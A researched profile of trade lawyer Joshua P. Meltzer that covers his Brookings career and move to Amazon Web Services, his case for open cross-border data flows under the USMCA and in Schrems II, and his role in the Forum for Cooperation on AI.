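# Joshua P. Meltzer: Australian trade diplomat, Brookings scholar and advocate of international cooperation on AI

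## Career: law, Australian diplomacy, Brookings and Amazon

Joshua P. Meltzer is an Australian trade lawyer and former diplomat. He spent at least thirteen years at the Brookings Institution, a nonprofit research organization in Washington, where he wrote about digital trade, which covers goods and services ordered or delivered over the internet and trade that depends on moving data between countries. That work led him into the international governance of artificial intelligence. By March 2026 he had left for Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that rents computing power and data storage to companies and governments. Brookings disclosed the move in a footnote to *USMCA Forward 2026*, a report on North American trade by Anner, Appleton and colleagues that Meltzer helped edit.

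### From Monash to the Washington embassy

Meltzer earned degrees in law and commerce at Monash University in Melbourne, then a master's (LL.M.) and a research doctorate (S.J.D.) in law at the University of Michigan. Michigan's S.J.D. requires a dissertation of publishable quality that makes an original contribution to legal literature. Meltzer's biographies don't give the subject or date of his dissertation. It is missing from Michigan's digital series, but this means very little, because the university puts a dissertation online only if the candidate agrees, and the series has none dated between 1932 and 2011.

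His earliest traceable publication, "State Sovereignty and the Legitimacy of the WTO", appeared in 2005 in the University of Pennsylvania Journal of International Law's *Volume 26 (2004-2005), Issue 4*, an issue built around a December 2004 conference at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the Geneva body through which most of the world's governments agree on trade rules and argue over breaches of them. The article may reflect his main interests as a young scholar, but whether it came out of his doctorate is unknown. Years later, ITIF's *Joshua Meltzer*, a profile from a Washington think tank on technology policy, still listed the legitimacy of the WTO and the G20 as one of his subjects.

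He practised law at Sackville Wilks & Co in Melbourne and worked as a trade lawyer and negotiator at Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. He then handled trade, climate and energy at the Australian embassy in Washington. The fullest account of these years comes from the Australian and New Zealand Society of International Law (ANZSIL), where he was a keynote speaker at the 2019 conference. The World Bank's *Joshua Meltzer* lists the same three posts in nearly the same words, so it probably draws on the same text and adds little independent confirmation.

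None of these biographies dates the posts or names a negotiation he worked on. "Trade negotiator" can describe someone who led talks on a treaty chapter or someone who checked the drafting, so his level of responsibility is unclear. The only clear point about timing is that his diplomatic service ended before May 2012, when he was already at Brookings.

### Fellow and senior fellow at Brookings

Brookings employs scholars to study public policy and present their findings to officials, legislators and the press. Its staff directory, *Experts*, lists more than 250 people under a confusing range of titles. Fellows and senior fellows normally work at Brookings as their main job, while nonresident fellows have a main job elsewhere. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for example, is a nonresident distinguished fellow and heads the WTO. Senior fellow is the higher of the two resident ranks, and senior fellows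 typically write, run projects, raise money for them and speak in public as specialists. They do not speak for Brookings, which attributes the conclusions of its publications to their authors alone.

Meltzer had joined the Global Economy and Development program by 16 May 2012, when he testified before the House Committee on Small Business at a hearing on what American trade strategy could do for small exporters. In his statement, *The Significance of the Trans-Pacific Partnership for the United States* (2012), he identified himself as a fellow. He began with the poor prospects of the Doha Round, the WTO's long-running attempt at a new global trade deal. The Trans-Pacific Partnership was the alternative, a regional agreement that the United States was then negotiating with other Pacific countries.

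The other half of his early work was on climate, in line with his embassy brief. ITIF says he researched the links between climate change and trade, as well as trade policy and access to the internet. The European Internet Forum also says that, as a fellow, he worked on how action against climate change can affect trade. His digital work was growing too, and in July 2013 ITIF listed him for an event on PRISM, the American surveillance program that Edward Snowden had exposed the month before, and the damage it might do to digital trade policy.

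In *Examining the EU Safe Harbor Decision and Impacts for Transatlantic Data Flows* (2015), his testimony to two House subcommittees on 3 November 2015, Meltzer gave his title as senior fellow. The European Union's highest court had just struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement under which American companies received Europeans' personal data, and Congress wanted to know what would follow. His promotion from fellow therefore came between the two hearings. His ITIF profile, which includes an event from February 2015, still lists him as a fellow, but organizations often leave such profiles unchanged for years, so it cannot be used to date the promotion.

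In 2019 he was leading the Brookings Digital Economy and Trade Project, according to ANZSIL. He was also still working on climate, including the law and regulation of financing infrastructure that meets climate and development needs. On 30 November 2022 he told a Senate Finance subcommittee in his *Prepared Testimony of Joshua P. Meltzer* (2022) that he worked on digital trade and emerging technologies such as AI. He said the views in the testimony were his own and not those of Brookings. In his later years at Brookings he also led its initiative on the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and co-led the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a dialogue among officials and outside experts.

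### Teaching, testimony and advice

Alongside these posts Meltzer taught law, mostly part-time. He was an adjunct professor at Georgetown's law school and the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in 2012, and was still at Johns Hopkins in late 2015. By 2019 ANZSIL listed both among his past posts, along with a guest lectureship at Columbia, and he was teaching digital trade at Melbourne and emerging technologies and the law at Monash. In May 2024 an online biography from CEPR, a European network of economists, also listed teaching at McGill and Toronto.

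Of Meltzer's posts, the one at Melbourne is most likely to be current. Melbourne Law School's staff profile *Dr Joshua Meltzer*, online in June 2026, lists teaching in that year's master's program. His title there is also "senior fellow", but it is unrelated to his Brookings rank. According to the profile, he previously taught at Toronto and gave a course on e-commerce and digital trade for the British foreign ministry's diplomatic academy.

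Besides Congress, he testified to the United States International Trade Commission, a federal agency that investigates trade questions, and to the European Parliament. Descriptions of his testimony changed with his work, from trade and climate change (ANZSIL, 2019) to digital trade (CEPR, 2024). He was also an expert witness in Schrems II, the European lawsuit over transfers of personal data to the United States.

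Meltzer served on Australia's National Data Advisory Council for about six years. GovTech Review's *Experts appointed to National Data Advisory Council* names him among the council's outside experts, with the epidemiologist Fiona Stanley and the data-ethics consultant Ellen Broad. The council first met in March 2019 to advise on how government could share more of its data without losing security or public trust, according to iTnews' *National Data Advisory Council replaces member after just one meeting*. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *National Data Advisory Council Meeting Reports* record thanks to him as an outgoing member at the meeting of 18 March 2025.

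His other advisory work is harder to date. He consulted for the World Bank on trade and privacy while still a fellow at Brookings, so by 2015 at the latest. Later biographies also list him as an adviser on data governance to the G20 group of large economies and to APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. The International Risk Podcast's *Joshua P. Meltzer* lists him as part of an expert community on "data free flow with trust" at the OECD, the Paris-based organization of mostly rich countries. The Japanese government popularized the phrase, which means letting data move between countries that protect it.

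The evidence for two other roles is weaker. The Org's *Joshua Meltzer*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, states that he founded Policyware, an education-technology company, in January 2021 and began serving in June 2023 as a visiting expert for an advisory committee at NIST, the American standards agency. None of his institutional biographies mentions either role.

### The move to Amazon Web Services

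Meltzer left Brookings for Amazon Web Services, probably in the winter of 2025–26. His latest byline on the Brookings website is dated 2 December 2025, and the Brookings directory did not list him on 10 February 2026. Neither date is conclusive, since a byline can appear after its author has left and a directory can be slow to reflect a departure. According to a footnote in the March report, he edited it "before transitioning to his new role at Amazon Web Services". Brookings gave neither his new title nor his start date, and no public announcement of the appointment has turned up.

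Some biographies contradict this. Melbourne Law School still introduced him as a Brookings senior fellow in June 2026, as did The International Risk Podcast in September. But both also present him as a current member of the National Data Advisory Council, which he had left by the spring of 2025, so their text was more than a year out of date on that point. The footnote is better evidence because it comes from the employer he left and concerns a report he edited.

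The move raises the question of whether Amazon had funded his research. Amazon is not among the donors to the USMCA initiative named in the acknowledgements of the report by Anner and colleagues. The corporate donors are Brookfield Asset Management, George Weston, Greenbrier, Magna, McCain Foods, Rio Tinto, Saputo and TD Bank. They work in finance, food, mining, rail cars and car parts, and several have a clear interest in open North American borders. Brookings says that donations do not influence its analysis.

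The acknowledgements show corporate funding for Meltzer's trade work and do not name Amazon, but they cannot rule out a gift from Amazon to Brookings as a whole. They cover one initiative, and its donors are described as "including but not limited to" those named. Brookings refers readers to its annual report for the full list of contributors to the institution. Amazon, his new employer, has a direct stake in the subject he worked on at Brookings, because it keeps its cloud customers' data in many countries and rules on where data may go affect its costs and sales.

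### Digital trade and the agreements that govern it

An example helps explain some of the terms in those rules. Suppose a restaurant in Mexico subscribes online to accounting software from a company in Toronto and uses it through a browser. This is digital trade, and no goods cross a border. Each night the restaurant's sales and payroll records travel to the company's servers in Toronto, which is a **cross-border data flow**. Nobody has bought or sold the payroll records, but the service cannot run without them. Much ordinary trade also depends on data flows. For example, a car-parts maker with plants in two countries sends orders, designs and personnel files between them.

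Suppose Mexico passes a law requiring payroll records to stay on servers in Mexico. Lawyers call a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country **data localization**. The company must rent or build server capacity there, or give up the market. A government can also allow transfers only under certain conditions. European law broadly does this, allowing personal data to leave if it remains adequately protected. A strict enough condition can have much the same effect as localization.

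A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments limit how they may treat each other's goods, services and companies. The older provisions limit tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Modern agreements also constrain domestic regulation, for instance by forbidding rules that favour local firms. Governments mostly enforce these agreements against each other. In the example, the Toronto company would take its complaint to the Canadian government, which could challenge the Mexican law before a panel. If Mexico lost and kept the law, Canada could withdraw some trade benefits.

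The WTO's main agreements date from the mid-1990s and contain few rules written for the internet, so governments have put most digital rules into regional treaties. Chapter 19 of the USMCA, which took effect on 1 July 2020, covers digital trade. It protects cross-border data flows and bans most requirements to locate servers in a country as a condition of doing business there. Its source-code clause bars governments from demanding a company's software code as a condition of market access. A government may still restrict data transfers for a legitimate public purpose if the restriction is not disguised protectionism and goes no further than necessary, and a regulator or court may still require code for a specific investigation.

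Such rules last only as long as the treaty that contains them. Christopher Sands, introducing the report by Anner and colleagues, recalls that the USMCA's predecessor, NAFTA, had no procedure for updates and so could not adapt to e-commerce or artificial intelligence. The USMCA has a joint review after six years, and the first fell in 2026. Each government may renew for sixteen years, withdraw on six months' notice, or carry on without renewing. If one carries on without renewing, the three governments hold a review every year, and the agreement expires in 2036 unless all of them agree to extend it.

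Data rules also differ from tariffs as trade barriers. A tariff is openly a charge on foreign goods, and negotiators can exchange one rate for another. Restrictions on data usually come from laws about privacy, policing, banking or national security, which lawmakers may have written without trade in mind. A trade lawyer who wants data to move freely is therefore asking governments to accept limits on how they regulate at home.

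## His case for open data flows, and the objections to it

Meltzer has argued since at least 2013 that governments should accept such limits, because more and more trade depends on moving data. He made the case in an April 2013 working paper, *The Internet, Cross-Border Data Flows and International Trade*, and again in a 2015 journal article of the same title. The article covers companies that sell products such as software and films entirely online, as well as companies that sell other things but use the internet to manage supply chains, deal with customers and rent computing power.

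In *Supporting the Internet as a Platform for International Trade* (2014), Meltzer focused on small firms and developing countries. Exporting used to require offices or distributors abroad, which few small firms could afford. Online marketplaces now let them reach foreign customers at much lower cost. eBay and FedEx, which both earn money when small sellers ship goods abroad, supported the paper. Meltzer also discussed small firms and developing countries in his *Testimony before the European Parliament, Committee on International Trade*. Another 2014 paper, *The Importance of the Internet and Transatlantic Data Flows*, covers trade and investment between the United States and Europe.

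His statement to the US International Trade Commission, *Global digital trade 1*, adds the argument that using data makes companies more productive, which helps them compete at home and abroad. A restriction on data therefore works like a tax on something many industries need. Medical researchers in Europe, for example, had to cut back sharply on sharing clinical data with American partners after a European court ruling in July 2020.

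Localization adds the cost of duplicate servers. A cloud company keeps its prices down by serving many countries from a few large data centers, and it loses much of that saving if each country requires a data center within its borders. Large companies can usually absorb the expense, but a small foreign supplier may leave the market, and its local customers then pay more or do without.

### The figures and the proposed rules

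Slides for a July 2019 seminar, Meltzer's *Digital Trade*, give the main numbers he was using at the time:

| Figure | Source he cites |
|---|---|
| Data flows raised world GDP by 3.5%, or about $2.8 trillion, in 2014, and could add up to $11 trillion by 2025 | McKinsey, 2016 |
| A 10% rise in internet penetration in an exporting country raises its exports by 1.9% | World Bank |
| E-commerce sales exceeded $25 trillion in 2015, and 90% of them were between businesses | UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, 2017 |

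These figures support his claim that the internet matters to trade well beyond the technology sector. They are much weaker evidence of the cost of any particular law. McKinsey's estimate covers all data flows, while a privacy law might block a small fraction of them or only make them more expensive. The World Bank figure concerns internet access, not legal restrictions. UNCTAD's total includes domestic as well as international sales.

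In *Governing Digital Trade*, Meltzer (2019) proposed protecting data flows through trade agreements, building on existing WTO rules and newer regional treaties. He also proposed that regulators cooperate across borders on matters such as privacy, so that each could let data leave the country without giving up its own standards. This cooperation matters because a trade rule can forbid a restriction without solving the problem that led a government to adopt it.

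### A data law under the USMCA

Article 19.11 of the USMCA shows how a rule on data flows works in practice. Take again the Mexican restaurant and the Toronto company that handles its payroll records. Suppose Mexico now forbids employers to send payroll records abroad unless every employee consents in writing, and gives workers' privacy as the reason. If Canada challenged the law, a panel would work through roughly these steps:

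1. **Does the article apply?** It protects transfers made for the business of an investor or service supplier from another member country. The Toronto company qualifies. Most data that governments hold falls outside the chapter, and banks have separate rules.
2. **Does the law prohibit or restrict a transfer?** It does, because one employee's refusal would keep that person's records in Mexico.
3. **Does the law have a legitimate public policy objective?** Privacy would almost certainly count. The same chapter requires each government to have a legal framework protecting personal information.
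4. **Is the law discriminatory or a disguised restriction on trade?** Here Mexico has a problem. Under a footnote to the article, a measure fails if it treats transfers differently solely because they cross a border and so puts foreign suppliers at a competitive disadvantage. Mexico would need another reason for the difference, for example that its inspectors cannot examine a server in Toronto.
5. **Does the law restrict transfers more than necessary?** Canada could propose encryption, or a contract holding the Toronto company to Mexican privacy standards. If either would protect workers as well with less disruption, the law fails.

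Mexico would probably lose with the law as written. It would have a better chance with a law that set the same security standards for every company handling payroll records, wherever its servers were.

Storage requirements face a stricter rule, Article 19.12, which bans governments from making companies use local servers. If Mexico allowed the records to go to Toronto but required the company to keep a copy on a Mexican server, it might not breach Article 19.11, since the data could still leave, but it would breach Article 19.12. Unlike the equivalent article in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, Article 19.12 has no public-policy exception of its own. Mexico would have to rely on the USMCA's general exceptions, which cover some measures needed to enforce privacy laws, or on the agreement's essential security exception.

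It is unclear how strictly a panel would apply these tests. In the agreement's first five years, governments asked panels to rule on disputes over dairy quotas, solar panels, cars and genetically modified maize, but none over data.

### Schrems II

Meltzer also made his argument in Schrems II, the lawsuit over Europe's conditions on data transfers. The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems had complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was transferring his data to its American parent, where US intelligence agencies might obtain it. In a draft finding, the commissioner called his objections well-founded. She then asked the Irish High Court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the only court that can strike down an EU decision.

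Facebook opposed the referral, and Meltzer wrote an expert report for the company. According to The Irish Times' *Facebook says disclosures to US agencies have ‘appropriate safeguards’*, he estimated that restricting transfers of personal data to the United States could cost the EU economy €118–190 billion. EU services exports to the United States could fall by up to 6.7 percent, and foreign investment in the EU would decline, especially in industries that rely heavily on data. He considered the headline estimates low because they left out some of the effect on services trade.

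Fortune (2017) reported that Facebook had warned the case could reduce EU output by up to 1.3 percent. That was about €190 billion at the time, so the figure was probably Meltzer's upper estimate expressed as a percentage. Both percentages also match a 2013 study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, for the US Chamber of Commerce. His report probably drew on that study, which modelled a severe disruption in which most legal routes for transfers closed.

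The court seems to have received Meltzer's evidence only in writing. The Data Protection Commission's *Transcripts of the substantive hearing before the Irish High Court* list five expert witnesses who gave evidence in person in February and March 2017, including Peter Swire and Stephen Vladeck for Facebook. Meltzer is not among them, so it appears nobody cross-examined him about his numbers. Ms Justice Caroline Costello decided that October to refer the case. Whatever weight she gave his estimates, they could not settle the legal question of whether there were good grounds to doubt that the transfer rules protected Europeans' rights.

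On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on the two main legal routes companies had been using to transfer personal data. It struck down Privacy Shield, the successor to Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive the data if they signed up to a set of privacy principles. It did so because US surveillance law did not limit collection to what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. The court upheld standard contractual clauses, which are model terms, approved by the European Commission, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But exporters now had to check whether the destination country's law allowed the recipient to keep its promises. If it did not, they had to add safeguards or stop sending the data.

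In *The Court of Justice of the European Union in Schrems II*, published by Brookings, Meltzer wrote that the ruling closed off key mechanisms for sending personal data to the United States, with important effects on trade, cloud computing and AI. This proved too strong, because companies lost Privacy Shield but kept using standard contractual clauses, with extra safeguards and considerable legal doubt. Still, keeping data in Europe became the safest choice for many of them, a result close to data localization, though no law required it.

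The Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Facebook's own transfers in August 2020 and adopted its final decision on 12 May 2023, according to the Irish High Court's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Data Protection Commission* (2024). The regulator fined the company, by then called Meta, €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. On 10 July 2023, before the suspension took effect, the European Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework to replace Privacy Shield.

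The Framework rests on an October 2022 order by President Biden that limited American surveillance and created a new body to hear Europeans' complaints. The EU's General Court upheld the Framework in September 2025, and the French legislator who had challenged it appealed. Another pending appeal could affect the standard clauses. LexisNexis' *CJEU recognises Meta's direct interest in Bindl appeal* (2025) reports that the Court of Justice allowed Meta to join that appeal in support of the European Commission. In November 2025, companies could use either route to send data to the United States, but the legal future of both was uncertain.

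### Privacy as a right

Privacy advocates would reject the kind of calculation in Meltzer's report for Facebook. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and people do not lose a right because respecting it is expensive. Brookings' *The oracle at Luxembourg* compares the standing of privacy in the Court of Justice to American reverence for the First Amendment. An American court would not let a government censor newspapers even if censorship raised GDP. Also, a person whose data reaches a foreign intelligence agency gains little from higher services exports, and may never find out that it happened.

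In *Governing Digital Trade*, Meltzer acknowledges that sending personal data to a country with weaker protection can undermine privacy standards at home, and that governments increasingly turn to data localization for this reason. He proposes that regulators cooperate to protect the data once it is abroad.

Privacy law is also a limited tool against surveillance. Brookings' *Why Schrems II requires US-EU agreement on surveillance and privacy* points out that American and European intelligence agencies share information. Stricter limits on American surveillance would therefore achieve little unless governments also agreed on common standards. Critics of the Schrems II ruling add that EU law judges foreign surveillance but exempts much of the surveillance by its own members' intelligence agencies.

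Some of this disagreement is about values, and more evidence will not resolve it. It would still help to know whether data stored in Europe is safer from intelligence agencies than data sent to the United States under contract, but outsiders can't easily find out because the agencies keep most of the relevant information secret.

The economic forecasts are slightly easier to check. EU services exports to the United States grew in the three years between Privacy Shield and its replacement. But the economy was also recovering from the pandemic, and the large disruption on which Meltzer based his figures never happened, because most transfers continued. A better test would compare similar firms before and after a restriction that stopped their transfers. Still, the episode counts against treating his estimates as the economic cost of the court's decision. The court demanded stronger protection,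 the United States changed its surveillance rules, and the predicted losses did not appear.

### Room for future laws

Another objection is that trade agreements restrict lawmakers before they know what rules they will need. A legislature can amend a bad privacy law within months, but changing a treaty requires other governments to agree. *Trade Law in a Data-Driven Economy* (2021) lists risks from the digital economy, including winner-take-all companies, public and private surveillance, social polarization and threats to national security. It argues that trade agreements should defer to national regulation and help governments learn from each other's attempts. Critics similarly argue that source-code clauses could restrict future AI laws.

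Meltzer can point to the exceptions in agreements such as the USMCA, and to his proposals for cooperation between regulators. He and his critics are fairly close on cooperation. They disagree mainly over who should bear the burden of proof when a law restricts data flows. Under Article 19.11 of the USMCA, the regulating government must show that its restriction is necessary. Under a more deferential agreement, the complaining government would have to show that the restriction was unreasonable or a cover for protectionism.

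Existing laws could help decide between them. Since September 2023 Quebec has required organizations to assess the privacy risks before sending personal information outside the province, and no USMCA panel has ruled against it. This suggests that Chapter 19 leaves room for at least moderate conditions on transfers. But officials may still drop proposals after their lawyers warn of a trade dispute. Internal legal advice and early drafts of bills would show how often that happens, but governments rarely publish them.

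### Washington's retreat and the 2026 review

The critics won over the American government in October 2023, at least for a time. The United States had been among the main supporters of strong data rules in WTO talks on e-commerce, but the Biden administration withdrew its support for proposals to protect data flows and source code and to restrict data localization. It said Congress needed room to debate how to regulate technology companies. Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published a text in July 2024 that contained no binding rules on data flows or localization. The United States did not endorse it.

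The second Trump administration has returned to opposing other countries' restrictions, mostly through direct pressure and bilateral deals. A February 2025 presidential memorandum listed foreign limits on data flows among the practices that harm American companies, and an October 2025 trade agreement with Malaysia included commitments on data transfers. But since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, Russia and four other countries. By the end of 2025 American policy favoured open data flows with trading partners and restrictions on transfers to adversaries. This policy is narrower than the general rules Meltzer has argued for, and its restrictions make it harder for the United States to object when other governments restrict data for security reasons.

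The USMCA and a 2019 agreement with Japan remained among the few agreements that bound the United States to detailed data rules. Meltzer's USMCA initiative at Brookings studied how the agreement was working and published the *USMCA Forward* reports. He also kept a tracker of changes in tariffs, which had become a more immediate problem for North American trade than data rules. In March 2025 the United States imposed new duties on Canadian and Mexican goods, then exempted those that met the USMCA's requirements on where a product is made.

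On 1 July 2026 the United States refused to extend the agreement in its current form, which triggered the annual reviews and left the agreement due to expire in 2036. Chapter 19 remained in force, and because the refusal applied to the whole agreement, it does not show that Washington wanted to abandon the data rules in particular. But a data center may operate for decades, and a company deciding where to build one can no longer assume that Articles 19.11 and 19.12 will apply throughout that time.

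## The Forum for Cooperation on AI and his part in it

Meltzer had proposed cross-border cooperation among privacy regulators, and the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI) applies the same kind of cooperation to artificial intelligence. Brookings runs it with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels. The forum brings together experts from companies, universities and civil society with officials of seven governments: the United States, Canada, Britain, the EU, Japan, Australia and Singapore.

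The Brookings Institution gives 2019 as the Forum's founding year, but Meltzer said early 2020 at a launch event, according to the transcript, Brookings Institution's *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021). Brookings and CEPS probably agreed to work together in 2019 and organized the Forum over the following months. Its first roundtable was in June 2020. According to CEPS's *FCAI publishes progress report* (2021), the Forum began as a transatlantic dialogue, and Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later.

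Before the Forum's dialogue on 23 July 2026, for example, participants received a briefing guide on that summer's AI summits, with questions to discuss. They then talked in two panels. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) published the guide and a summary of the conversation as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The summary names no speakers because the Forum follows the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

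Melbourne Law School calls the Forum a "track 1.5" dialogue, a term for talks that mix serving officials with outsiders such as academics and former officials. Track 1 means official talks between governments, and track 2 means talks among outsiders only. Nobody negotiates in a track 1.5 dialogue, so an official can try out an idea, or warn that another country's draft law will cause trouble abroad, without committing a government. It also means the meeting cannot produce a binding agreement.

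Unofficial talks can still affect official ones. A speaker quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) thought that without earlier track 2 dialogues, AI would probably not have been among the results of the November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva the following May. The Forum has less scope for such an effect because most of its members also meet at the G7 and the OECD, so an idea raised at the Forum could reach them by several other routes.

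### From national policies to sovereign AI

Participants in the early dialogues compared national AI policies and discussed risk, technical standards and joint research. By October 2022, they were examining Canada's AI bill and how companies would prove that their products complied with the EU's proposed AI Act. In May 2023, they discussed generative AI, such as ChatGPT and other systems that produce text or images, and whether new laws should single out AI or apply regardless of the technology used.

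At a meeting a year later, the Forum's leaders discussed AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. They also compared two ways of governing AI internationally, through a network of existing bodies or through a new central one. Meltzer and his co-authors later argued for the network.

The institutes were also the subject of Dialogue 24, almost certainly held on 15 November 2024. The Brookings Institution's list of meetings gives the year as 2025, but the entry comes between dialogues of October 2024 and February 2025, and it places the meeting just before the institutes' first network meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024.

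In 2025 the agenda moved towards the resources behind AI. The July dialogue covered "sovereign AI", countries' attempts to control the models, data and computing power they depend on. In November participants discussed the electricity and water that data centers consume. Dialogue 29, on 31 March 2026, was about who benefits from AI. Participants said that rapid technical advances were not automatically producing broad economic gains, and they wanted measures of adoption that governments could compare across economies. Further dialogues followed in April and July.

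### The October 2021 report

The Forum published its most detailed proposals early on, in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (2021), which drew on the first eight roundtables and on interviews with participants. Cameron Kerry, a Brookings fellow and former acting US commerce secretary, wrote it with Meltzer, Alex Engler of Brookings, and Andrea Renda and Rosanna Fanni of CEPS.

Their seven reasons for cooperation are largely economic. AI research needs a great deal of data, computing power and talent, so governments waste money if each builds everything alone. Different national rules can force a company to make several versions of one product, which hurts small firms most. Under compatible rules, a specialist firm could sell one component in many countries, and a product might combine a language model from Canada with video analysis from Japan. They also warn against unjustified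 restrictions on data, which is Meltzer's older argument applied to AI. The remaining reasons are to build trust through shared democratic principles, to use AI against problems such as climate change, and to defend human rights against authoritarian uses of the technology, especially China's.

The authors did not want every country to pass the same law. They wanted regulatory alignment, which means making national rules compatible enough that one product or test can satisfy several of them. They suggested a range of instruments, from exchanging good practice to mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's tests, and finally joint action. Their 15 recommendations fall into three groups:

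| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| National rules | 1. Consider international cooperation when writing AI policy<br>2. Refine a common approach to responsible AI<br>3. Agree on a definition of AI<br>4. Agree on the outline of a risk-based approach<br>5. Set "redlines" for unacceptable uses<br>6. Cooperate within sectors such as health and finance<br>7. Create a joint platform for regulatory experiments<br>8. Share experience of AI in government<br>9. Cooperate on audits and enforcement<br>10. Assess how data rules affect AI |
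| Standards and trade | 11. Develop standards step by step, starting with basic terms<br>12. Coordinate on China's participation in standards bodies<br>13. Extend trade rules on standards from goods to services<br>14. Fund wider participation in standards bodies |
| Joint research | 15. Agree on criteria and management for large international projects |

Some of these recommendations are specific enough to check, but others ask governments to "step up" cooperation they had already begun, so almost any later meeting could count as compliance. The authors acknowledged that participants endorsed cooperation in general more readily than they committed to particular steps.

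### What happened to the recommendations

The common definition of AI has made the most progress. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses very similar wording. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the Forum's April 2026 dialogue saw the OECD's principles and definition as among the closest things to a universal reference point. But the Forum deserves little of the credit, because OECD experts were already working on the definition in 2021 and the Forum's report built on their work.

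Governments have moved further apart on how to regulate AI risks. The forum's 2021 report described American and European policy as broadly parallel, since both favoured stricter treatment of riskier uses. The EU's AI Act turned this into legal duties for high-risk systems, but in 2026 the EU postponed those duties by 16 months. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain advanced models before release, and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Participants in the July dialogue saw growing agreement about what the risks are, including biological threats and disruption to jobs, but it is harder to agree on what companies should be legally required to do about them.

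The recommended platform for regulatory experiments would have collected results from "sandboxes", schemes that let companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision. There is no sign that the seven governments have set one up. Singapore has its own sandbox, which matches companies with outside testers who check for problems such as discrimination in hiring. Singapore also offers free testing tools that other countries can use. The OECD's Policy Navigator, an online database of AI policies in more than 80 countries, does some of the intended information-sharing.

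In April 2026, some participants said that small organizations and civil society groups had relatively little access to the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They also said that organizations outside the EU struggled to influence the standards for the AI Act, even though companies elsewhere may end up following them. The 2021 report recommended more funding for participation, which would help with travel and staff time but would not give a foreign organization a vote in a European committee.

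### Joint research on climate and privacy

The recommendation on joint research led to a more detailed proposal in 2022. The 2021 report had cited CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the Human Genome Project as models. It called for a project too large for one government, with results open to poorer countries as well. It also suggested that officials might settle differences over data and risk more easily while working on a shared project than in the abstract.

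At a roundtable on 10 February 2022, participants considered climate change, public health, economic measurement and technologies for sharing data privately. The Brookings Institution's *AI cooperation on the ground* then recommended two priorities: using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and speeding up privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing the personal information in it.

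Federated learning is one such technology. Hospitals in Canada, Japan and France could use it to train a model to detect a rare disease. Each hospital would train a copy of the model on its own patient records and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which would combine them. Because the records never leave the hospital, the method avoids some of the legal obstacles that Meltzer had studied since Safe Harbor. Others remain, since an attacker can sometimes infer personal details from the changes to a model.

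The seven governments do not appear to have followed up with a joint project on the scale of CERN. None of the 15 dialogues listed between October 2022 and March 2026 was mainly about joint research. The 2021 report had warned that geopolitical rivalry and protectionism would make such a project difficult.

### Meltzer's part

Meltzer helped found the Forum and led it with Kerry and Renda. He co-wrote the 2021 report for the Forum and, with Kerry and other colleagues, the February 2025 paper *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Euronews (2023) named the three men as the Forum's founders when it announced that they would curate an AI summit on 8 November 2023.

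The transcript of the launch event on 27 October 2021 is the clearest record of Meltzer's own contribution. Renda presented the recommendations on regulation, Kerry those on joint research, and Meltzer the four on standards and trade. One of the four was close to his specialty. A WTO agreement, which still covers only goods, encourages governments to base their technical rules on international standards. Meltzer wanted similar rules for services because many AI standards will apply mainly to services.

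Meltzer said that attempts to push through technically weak, China-centered standards did not seem to have succeeded in the main bodies working on AI, although the Chinese state's role in standards bodies alarmed some Western security officials. He warned that if democratic governments responded by taking control of standard-setting themselves, it could become another forum for geopolitical competition. He wanted China to keep taking part, with penalties for governments that stalled the bodies' work.

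His share of the written work is harder to identify because the 2021 report doesn't show who drafted which section. The published summaries of dialogues also leave out speakers' names. His presentation suggests that he took the lead on standards and trade, but doesn't prove it.

By June 2026, after Meltzer had left Brookings, the Forum's page listed Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi as its leaders. Brookings's *Closing the Data Gap for AI Policy* (2026) lists Tabassi as director of the institution's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative.

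Amazon, which later hired Meltzer, was giving money to Brookings while he worked there. The acknowledgements of the 2021 report list it among Brookings' donors, along with Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, but they do not show that Amazon paid for the Forum or for his research. Facebook, Google and Microsoft also supported CEPS. Brookings gave its usual assurance about donations, but several of these companies would save money if governments made their AI rules more compatible.

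### Evidence of influence

Nadine Dorries, then the British minister for digital policy, spoke at the launch and called the report "excellent" and "another helpful step". Brookings cites her praise and later described this as a step towards international collaboration on AI, but in her speech she meant a step towards deciding how to balance AI's benefits with its risks. She did not name any British policy that the report had changed. She had been in the job for just over a month, and her government both took part in the Forum and donated to Brookings.

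Jon Whittle, who ran the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, also praised the report at the launch. He agreed that countries should avoid duplicating one another's work and wanted to link national AI centers around the world. But Australia had already announced its own center and was discussing such a network with other governments, so his remarks are no reason to think the report changed Australian policy.

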